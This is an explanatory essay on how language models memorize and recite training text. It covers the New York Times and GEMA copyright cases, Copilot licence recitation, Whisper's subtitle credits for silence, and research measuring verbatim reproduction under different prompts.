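For each of the hundred examples in its lawsuit exhibit, The New York Times (2023) gave GPT-4 the beginning of an article and set the output beside the rest of the real text. Some prompts run to several paragraphs, but GPT-4 continued an article about the facial recognition company Clearview from its first seven words. Given the first 21 words of a report on Russian bounties in Afghanistan, it reproduced about 150 words exactly before omitting the word "that".

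The Times makes a claim about the model as well as its output. In its complaint, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2023), it alleges that the articles GPT-4 has memorized are unauthorized copies or derivative works.

OpenAI (2024) replied publicly on January 8, 2024. It called recitation a rare bug that is more common when pieces of a text appear on many public websites. It said the recited articles appeared to be years old and to have spread across several third-party sites. It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts.

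This explanation of why GPT-4 recited these articles is plausible but incomplete. It fits the finding that models had memorized the articles better than a baseline sample of news. But a crawler that visits the Times's own site repeatedly also creates duplicates, and the same page can enter a training corpus through more than one dataset. Finding out how much the third-party sites contributed would require counting each article's copies, by source, in GPT-4's training data, which isn't public.

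A developer still needs a licence or a legal defence to copy an article that many sites have republished. A Times article on another site is still the Times's work. If that site had permission to reprint it, the permission would normally cover only the site's own use, and if it had none, it had no rights to pass on.

The explanation could still help OpenAI on narrower points:

- **How typical the examples are.** If the hundred articles have unusually many copies, GPT-4 probably recites most Times articles less well.
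- **Intent.** US courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement, and accidental memorization of widely copied text looks less wilful than deliberate storage. However, a developer that knows repetition causes memorization also has a reason to look for repeated articles.
- **Missing credits.** If another site removed the Times's byline before the crawler arrived, OpenAI did not remove it from that copy.

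Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the Times rejected the accusation about its prompts and said the first few words or sentences of an article were enough. The exhibit supports this for some articles, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit in March 2026.

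### What the court has to decide

The Times's case is now part of a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. The most important is whether training on news articles is fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market.

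In its court filings, OpenAI now treats repetition as a main cause of memorization. It says a model may encounter the same news excerpt hundreds of times from different sources, and so learn it as if it were a common phrase. The company says it has removed duplicates since at least 2019, began catching near-duplicates with GPT-3, and later added a search for repeated phrases. It also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output.

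The exhibit shows GPT-4 reproducing long passages. If OpenAI removed near-duplicates from GPT-4's training data, as it did for GPT-3, this fits the evidence that deduplication misses many copies, especially when the pages around them differ.

OpenAI's brief reports several tests of how much its models recite:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim passages |
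| More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen articles | No recitation |
| More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| More than 250 million prompts by experts for three of the publisher groups | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with under 4.4% of each recited on average |

The first result shows how rarely users received this text, but it is weak evidence of how much the models had memorized, because most people don't paste in the opening of an old news article and OpenAI's safeguards block some attempts. Even at a rate of 24 in 20 million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 recited passages.

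The search also covered only works that the suing publishers claim as their own. An AP story that ChatGPT recited would normally not count, even if one of those publishers had printed it. These figures therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT recites agency copy.

The last result is harder to interpret because the number of works is large. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles, so even 1% would be about 60,000. Some of the listed works also have little copyright protection. OpenAI points to a 1941 set of sports results, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. A model might complete parts of such text from the template alone, which would be weak evidence that it had memorized protected journalism.

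To show that the training data contains their articles, the publishers use a test much like those for near-duplicates. The Times and the Daily News group seek an immediate ruling only where at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words, excluding quoted material. A reprint missing its last 30% would not meet the 80% threshold. PPC Land reports that cases below the threshold would go to a jury. A publisher without access to the training data must rely on a model's output, as in the test of repeated newspaper phrases by Veerbeek and colleagues.

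Agency copy could matter for the market factor because a news agency earns its money by licensing the same wording to many clients. A model that recites a new story could replace some of those sales. Old stories are less valuable, and OpenAI says that over 95% of the Times works at issue appeared before the company's founding in 2015. It also compares the 4.4% of an article that experts extracted with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in the earlier Google Books case, where the court found fair use.

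Earlier rulings differ on whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. In June 2025, two California judges held that training language models on books was fair use, though one stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. A Delaware court had rejected the defence for a legal research tool that competed with the source of its training data. None of these courts decided whether a model contains a copy of memorized text.

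Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

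### Song lyrics in Munich

The clearest ruling on memorized text concerns song lyrics. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the lyrics memorized in the models and those in their output were both infringing copies.

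European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception did not cover memorization, because keeping the lyrics in a reproducible form goes beyond analysing them. It also held that OpenAI was responsible for the output, not the users, whose prompts had been simple. The judgment was not final when issued, and an appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court.

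Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so repetition may explain why the models memorized them. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that explanation would not help a developer, because the infringement lies in the model's ability to reproduce the lyrics, whichever sites they came from. Deduplication would help the developer only if it stopped the model from memorizing them.

A week earlier, a British court reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings are not directly comparable, because the Munich court had outputs that reproduced the lyrics, and the British court applied UK law to an image model.

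### Code and news without their notices

Most open-source licences let anyone reuse code if they keep the copyright notice and licence terms with it. In November 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that GitHub Copilot reproduced their code without this boilerplate.

Programmers copy useful functions into many projects, sometimes without the original copyright notice. This repetition makes a model more likely to memorize the code without its author's name, as happened with GPT-2.

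The programmers relied partly on section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which restricts removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. In 2024, the trial judge dismissed those claims because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code, but he let a claim for breach of the open-source licences proceed. Later that year, a federal appeals court agreed to consider whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy.

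Models often recite code with small changes, so it matters whether a claim about a missing notice requires an identical copy. If it does, renaming one variable could defeat the claim. Ordinary copyright infringement covers substantially similar copies as well as identical ones.

News publishers also claim that OpenAI designed its text-extraction software to strip bylines and copyright notices when preparing training data. OpenAI replies that the software keeps useful text, and that anything lost from the rest of the page is a side effect. It cites a California ruling that fair users should not become liable because they "removed some boilerplate in doing so". In April 2025, Judge Stein allowed the claims of the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting to proceed but dismissed the Times's version, according to an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District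 of New York (2025). In its 2026 motion, OpenAI asks him to reject all the publishers' remaining claims under this section of the law.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Whether a model itself counts as a copy of an article affects who can be liable, and when. If it does, creating the model copies the article, and so does every download of its weights, even if nobody ever prompts the model to output the article. If the model can generate the article but doesn't contain a copy, the first copy may be made when someone obtains the output.

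In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits the article discusses.

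Under their approach, the probability of the output matters. The *Harry Potter* book that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces is easy to extract, while other memorized passages are too improbable ever to appear in practice. The difficult cases fall between these extremes, and the answer can depend on how much text the user supplies.

Suppose a news story has 600 tokens, and a user pastes in the first 50. The remaining 550 tokens make eleven passages of 50 tokens each. If the model has a one-half chance of reciting each passage correctly, given the correct text before it, its chance of printing the rest of the story in one go is

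$$0.5^{11} = \frac{1}{2048}.$$

A tester who prompts the model with the correct preceding text for each passage would recover about half the passages on the first attempt. Whether the model looks like a good or poor source of the article therefore depends on the test.

The amount of copied output also depends on the number of users. If 1,000 people paste in the opening of a story and the model has a 15% chance of continuing it verbatim, about 150 of them will receive a copy. At 0.1%, about one will. A court could consider how much infringing output the developer causes without deciding whether the weights contain a copy.

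Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model can infringe by producing something substantially similar to a protected work without memorizing it word for word, while memorized text may be legal to copy. They also dispute that extracting a work from a model shows that the model contains a copy of it. An encrypted file that nobody has the key to arguably isn't a usable copy, even though it holds all the information in the original. They add that extraction tests often depend on a user who already has part of the work and wants the rest.

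Other legal scholars disagree. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model has memorized a work when someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, and that such a model may meet the legal definition of a copy. The US Copyright Office has taken a similar view, reasoning that weights are stored in a lasting form. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no cases for this view.

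The objection about prompts is strongest when the user supplies most of the text. It is much weaker for the Clearview article, where a seven-word prompt produced several paragraphs, because the user could not have supplied the missing wording. The comparison with an encrypted file also fails when standard software and a short prompt are enough to recover the text. But Haviv and colleagues have a strong case for boilerplate, because a model that can recite the Apache notice has clearly memorized it, yet its recitation is not evidence of infringement.

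They recommend judging the risk from a model's outputs after setting aside facts, standard phrases and public-domain text. For news, this would mean testing realistic prompts, removing quotations and template wording from the matches, and counting how much of the agency's own prose remains. This would measure the harm a court could most easily recognize, but it would not settle whether the model contains a copy.

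### Book passages that are missing from the web

Copies on third-party websites may not explain all recitation of protected text. In March 2026, researchers reported that about 61% of the book passages they had extracted from production models were absent from two large web corpora. Copies in those corpora could therefore explain at most about 39% of the passages.

The missing passages may still have been repeated during training. Developers have used collections of whole books, where the same title can appear in several editions, and they sometimes train on selected text more than once. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 included books from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated books. An exact search can also miss near-copies, and a commercial developer's crawl may contain pages that public corpora lack.

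The finding weakens the claim that a model reproduced a book only because the book's text had spread across the web. A developer who makes that claim about a particular work would need to show where the copies in its own training data came from.

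## When a model falls back on boilerplate

A language model given an empty or vague prompt often produces text that was common in its training data, including verbatim licences, code and templates. A detailed prompt makes this much less likely. How often people see boilerplate therefore depends on their prompts as well as on what the model has memorized.

### Why a vague prompt favours copied text

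Suppose a model matched its training data perfectly. Let $n_d$ be the number of copies of a text $d$, and $P(c \mid d)$ the chance that the words before it would be the prompt $c$. The model would then continue with $d$ with probability

$$P(d \mid c) = \frac{n_d\,P(c \mid d)}{\sum_{d'} n_{d'}\,P(c \mid d')}.$$

When there is no prompt, every text fits equally well, so the model produces each one in proportion to its number of copies in the training data. If 50,000 of a million code files open with the same licence notice and the rest all open differently, the model begins 5% of its outputs with the notice and one in a million with the opening of any other given file. If the prompt is a line of code that never comes before the notice, the model won't produce the notice next, however many copies it was trained on.

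The notice opens only 5% of the files, but memorization gives it a much larger share of the text the model recites. If the model completes the notice 90% of the time and other files 0.1% of the time, about 4.5% of its outputs recite the notice and 0.1% recite anything else. The notice then accounts for 98% of the outputs that recite text.

Sampling settings can add to the effect. Many systems use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that was ten times as probable as another becomes about 27 times as probable. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) points out that sampling only from the most probable tokens can make unusual wording impossible.

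Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 outputs. The outputs covered many subjects, but the most common ones differed between model families. More than half of the text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, while Llama most often produced literary text. In the usual chat format, a similar prompt tended to produce a question about what the user wanted.

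About 7% of the outputs got stuck repeating a phrase. One Llama output repeated a request to follow someone on social media, with links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts that still worked in January 2026. The request looks like a web page footer, but Kwon and Zou did not search the training data for it, and many of the other links their models produced were invalid.

### Five kinds of prompt, checked against the whole corpus

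Barmina and colleagues did search the training data. Their test, PropMe, compares what a model recites when somebody tries to extract training text with what it recites otherwise. It covers three open models:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on the openly licensed Common Pile.
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on 30 billion tokens, two thirds from the Danish corpus Dynaword and one third from Common Pile.
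- OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, trained on Dolma 3.

DFM Decoder has two corpora, so there are four pairs of model and corpus. For each pair, the team collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens with each of five kinds of prompt. The first was only the start-of-document marker, and the second was the marker plus one common word. The third was an everyday sentence written by volunteers. The fourth was a sentence from a source similar to the training data but not part of it. The fifth was the first 50 tokens of a random training document, as in the prefix test.

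To keep the sentence prompts from becoming prefix tests by accident, the team discarded every sentence that occurred in the training data. For Dolma 3, that ruled out 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. They then looked up all 200,000 outputs in the full corpora. The table shows the share of outputs with a run of at least 50 tokens from the corpus, leaving out runs that only repeat themselves:

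| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence from a similar source | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

In three of the four pairs, the models recited at least as often with no prompt as when prompted with the openings of training documents. The difference is clear for OLMo 3 and smaller for Comma, while DFM Decoder's two rates for Danish are about equal. On another measure, which allows small differences in wording, the difference is too large to be chance only for OLMo 3. When prompted with everyday sentences, the models produced long recitations in fewer than 1% of outputs.

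The exception is DFM Decoder on Common Pile, and it fits the mechanism well. With no prompt, this model mostly writes Danish, the main language of its latest training. Prompting it with one common English word raised its rate from 1.9% to 6.5%.

Comparing DFM Decoder with Comma also shows that a model's default text can change while its memorized text stays. The further training cut long matches with Common Pile from 17.7% to 1.9% when the model had no prompt, but only from 13.6% to 11.4% when it was prompted with the openings of Common Pile documents. A developer who looked only at unprompted output would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

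A model recites more without a prompt than when the tester supplies training text, probably because a random document is rarely a much-copied one. Of the 1,000 Common Pile passages used as prompts, 938 occur once in the corpus, and Comma gave the true next 50 tokens in 0.9% of its outputs for these. For the 26 passages with ten or more copies, it did so in 48.5%. Unprompted generation favours the much-copied passages, so a prefix test on random documents doesn't set an upper limit on what the model will recite.

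### What the models recited

The team read 100 matching outputs for each model and kind of prompt, taking first those that occur in full in the corpus and then those with the longest matches. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them into categories, which the researchers verified. With no prompt, about half of Comma's long matches contained a licence or copyright notice, and about half looked like code, with some overlap. Of OLMo 3's 100 outputs, 72 were code or coding exercises. Because the team picked the longest matches, these shares don't describe all the recited text.

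Prompting with a sentence sometimes produced boilerplate from that sentence's genre. For example, after a sentence from an academic text, Comma might print an open-access licence notice. Everyday sentences led to Bible passages and reading exercises.

In Danish, DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of sales, rentals, auctions and probate cases from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. The first 50 tokens of the long passages it reproduced without a prompt occur a median of 4 times in Dynaword, compared with 25 times in Common Pile for Comma's passages. But Dynaword has only about 7 billion tokens and Common Pile has 464 billion, so the Danish passages are roughly ten times as frequent relative to the size of their corpus.

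The newspaper notices are weaker evidence of memorization than the licences. Only 6 of the 100 outputs the team read for this setting had a match of 50 tokens, and most of the others were short notices that occur in full in the corpus. A model that has learned the usual wording of such notices might produce a short one by chance. Notices from newspapers outside the training data would make a good matched comparison, which PropMe doesn't include.

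Exact duplication also doesn't explain all of the recitation. About 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long verbatim run whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% when it was prompted with document openings. Some of these runs may be filled-in templates with near-copies elsewhere in the corpus. Removing everything that looked like code lowered the rates, but Comma and OLMo 3 still recited more without a prompt than with one.

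All three are base models, which have not been trained to hold conversations. Chat training changes how a model responds to a vague prompt, so these rates don't apply to chatbots.

### Ordinary requests to chat models

For chat models, the closest evidence comes from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, which tested 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 ordinary requests, such as one for a travel blog post or a tutorial on changing a tyre. They measured how much of each answer consisted of runs of at least 50 characters that also occur in a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web.

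The average was about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models and about 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in two collections of real conversations with older models. The snapshot ends in March 2022 and leaves out private sources, so the true rates may be higher.

Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, far less than PropMe's 50 tokens. Some of the matches were distinctive, but many were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of answers containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

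The researchers compared the models with people to see how much of this overlap the tasks themselves produce. They used short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. More than half of the human texts in each group had no 50-character match. The models' median overlap was higher, at up to 7.5%.

Human film reviews still overlapped with the web by more than 7% on average, because some reviewers plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other sites. The models reused short pieces of existing text more regularly than people did, but people wrote the reviews with the most extreme copying.

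The human comparison shows that the models' wording is less original than the tasks require. It doesn't show that the models memorized particular pages, because a model that always chose the most common phrase would also have high overlap. The study's news test, described earlier, is better evidence of memorization because overlap was almost twice as high for events from before the training cutoff as for later ones.

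Overlap varied greatly with the type of request. Encyclopedia entries overlapped with the web by more than 27% on average, while half of the stories written from online writing prompts had no match. A request for an encyclopedia entry can be quite specific, so vague prompts aren't the only reason for reuse. Sometimes a detailed request leads the model to text that many sites have already published.

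### A licence in an empty file

The best-supported case of a model defaulting to boilerplate comes from GitHub (2021), which examined its coding assistant Copilot during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. A program searched 453,780 Python suggestions for those that shared at least 60 consecutive words or symbols with the training data. The investigator then removed repeats, standard lists and code that most programmers would write the same way, which left 41 recitations, or about one in every 11,000 suggestions.

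All 41 passages that Copilot repeated from its training data occurred in at least ten training files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. Copilot produced most of them near the beginning of a file, where the programmer had written little that was specific. In one case the file was empty and Copilot suggested the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

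This is good evidence because GitHub had the training data and counted the copies. It would be stronger if the study had also counted the common snippets that Copilot never recited. Programmers often do put a licence in an empty file, so the suggestion was a reasonable guess as well as a recitation. The study describes an early version of Copilot, and GitHub soon changed the product to wait until a file had some content.

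### Subtitle credits in silent recordings

Speech recognition models can also fall back on boilerplate when a recording contains no speech. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, often transcribes silence as a phrase such as "thank you for watching". *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects users' examples in several languages. One German output is a 2017 subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and a Romanian one is a reminder to like and subscribe.

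Healy reports an explanation from one of these users. Whisper was trained partly on online videos and their subtitles, and subtitlers often add a credit at the end, when nobody is speaking, so the model would have learned to associate silence with credits. This is conjecture, since nobody in the discussion had counted the credits in Whisper's training data. But the German example is hard to explain any other way, because knowing German wouldn't be enough to produce a particular broadcaster and year.

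In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that whisper-large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise. The part of Whisper that writes the text works like a language model guided by the audio, and Zolkepli argues that when the audio provides little guidance, this part continues with fluent text.

On another set of real recordings without speech, 53.6% of Whisper's outputs exactly matched entries in a list of 40,891 phrases. Most of the list came from earlier records of what Whisper wrote on audio without speech, so the matches show that it returns to the same phrases. They don't prove memorization, because they don't show where Whisper learned those phrases.

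Zolkepli also trained the model further on clips with no speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on clips in which a synthetic voice spoke the stock phrases. The best version wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-noise clips, and it recognized the phrases more often when the voice spoke them. Training examples can therefore correct the default, which is consistent with the subtitle explanation but doesn't test it. Testing it directly would require removing the credits from the original training data.

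### Chat models that name another company

Some chat models claim that a different company made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of confusion in 7 of 27 models, and *Just Ask* (2026) reports it for 11 of 41. These models named OpenAI most often. The rates are almost the same, but the studies used different models and questions, so they don't show whether the problem has become more or less common.

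Repeated web text is a plausible reason that models fall back on boilerplate. When the Chinese company iFlytek's model Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its maker, the company blamed widely used training data that contained OpenAI links. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. According to The Hindu, xAI engineer Igor Babushkin said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had accidentally picked some up.

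Babushkin had worked on Grok, so this account deserves some weight, but neither company published a count of the phrases in its training data. Both companies also had reason to prefer it to the suspicion that they had copied OpenAI's work. Li and colleagues found that the confused models wrote differently from the models they named, which is evidence against simple rebranding, but this doesn't rule out deliberate training on another model's answers, which would contain the same refusals and introductions.

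The two examples also involve different amounts of copying. Naming OpenAI takes only a word or two, and a model could learn to do it from thousands of differently worded pages. A refusal that cites OpenAI's policy is closer to boilerplate, and searching web corpora for its exact wording would help test whether the model memorized it.

By the same reasoning, a model that drafts a contract from a vague request might fill the gaps with the names, dates and clauses most common in its training data. This is conjecture, because *LLMs Generate Kitsch* argues in general terms that frequent topics in training become frequent in output, and doesn't trace any particular name or clause to copied text.

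### How to diagnose a suspected default

Suppose a company's drafting assistant keeps specifying Delaware law when users ask for a consultancy agreement, and the company wants to know whether copied contracts in the training data are the cause. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Vary the prompt.** Generate 200 drafts from a vague request and 200 from one that names two French companies. If 120 of the first set choose Delaware and only 10 of the second do, the clause behaves like a default. If the rate doesn't change, the cause may be an instruction that the company gave the assistant, so repeat the test without any hidden instructions. A result of zero in 200 doesn't mean that the clause never appears, because a true rate of up to about 1.5% could easily give that result.

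2. **Search the corpus for the phrase.** Look up several stretches of the clause, as for any other passage. The search should cover the examples used for chat training as well as the web text, since a few thousand model answers could teach the same habit.

3. **Count the copies, and count the alternatives too.** A count of 40,000 means little by itself. Suppose the corpus has 100,000 consultancy agreements, of which 40,000 choose Delaware and 20,000 each choose New York, California and England. A model that matched this mix would choose Delaware 40% of the time. If the choice depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.7 would raise that to

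$$\frac{0.4^{1/0.7}}{0.4^{1/0.7} + 3 \times 0.2^{1/0.7}} \approx 47\%.$$

The assistant used it in 60% of drafts, so something else probably contributes, perhaps chat training. Comparing the assistant with its base model at the same temperature would help test whether chat training plays a role.

4. **Compare a model trained without the extra copies.** The company can train two small models, one on the original contracts and one with 20,000 of the Delaware contracts replaced by other contracts of similar length and quality that choose no particular law. All four choices then have the same number of copies. If copying is the cause, the second model should choose Delaware about as often as the other three. Removing every Delaware contract would be a poorer test, because it would show only that the model learned the clause from its training data, not that the number of copies mattered. The company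 should also train each version several times.

Many companies can't retrain a model, but they can compare versions saved before and after a batch of contracts entered training, as with Comma and DFM Decoder. Other training text will also have changed between those versions. Companies can also train a copy of the model further on extra contracts that choose New York and see whether the default changes. A change would show that such contracts can shift the default, but not that they created the original one.

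If equalizing the number of copies removes the preference, limiting duplicates in the next training run should help, but if the preference comes from chat training, deduplicating the web text won't fix it. In either case, the assistant can ask the user which law should apply before drafting the contract.
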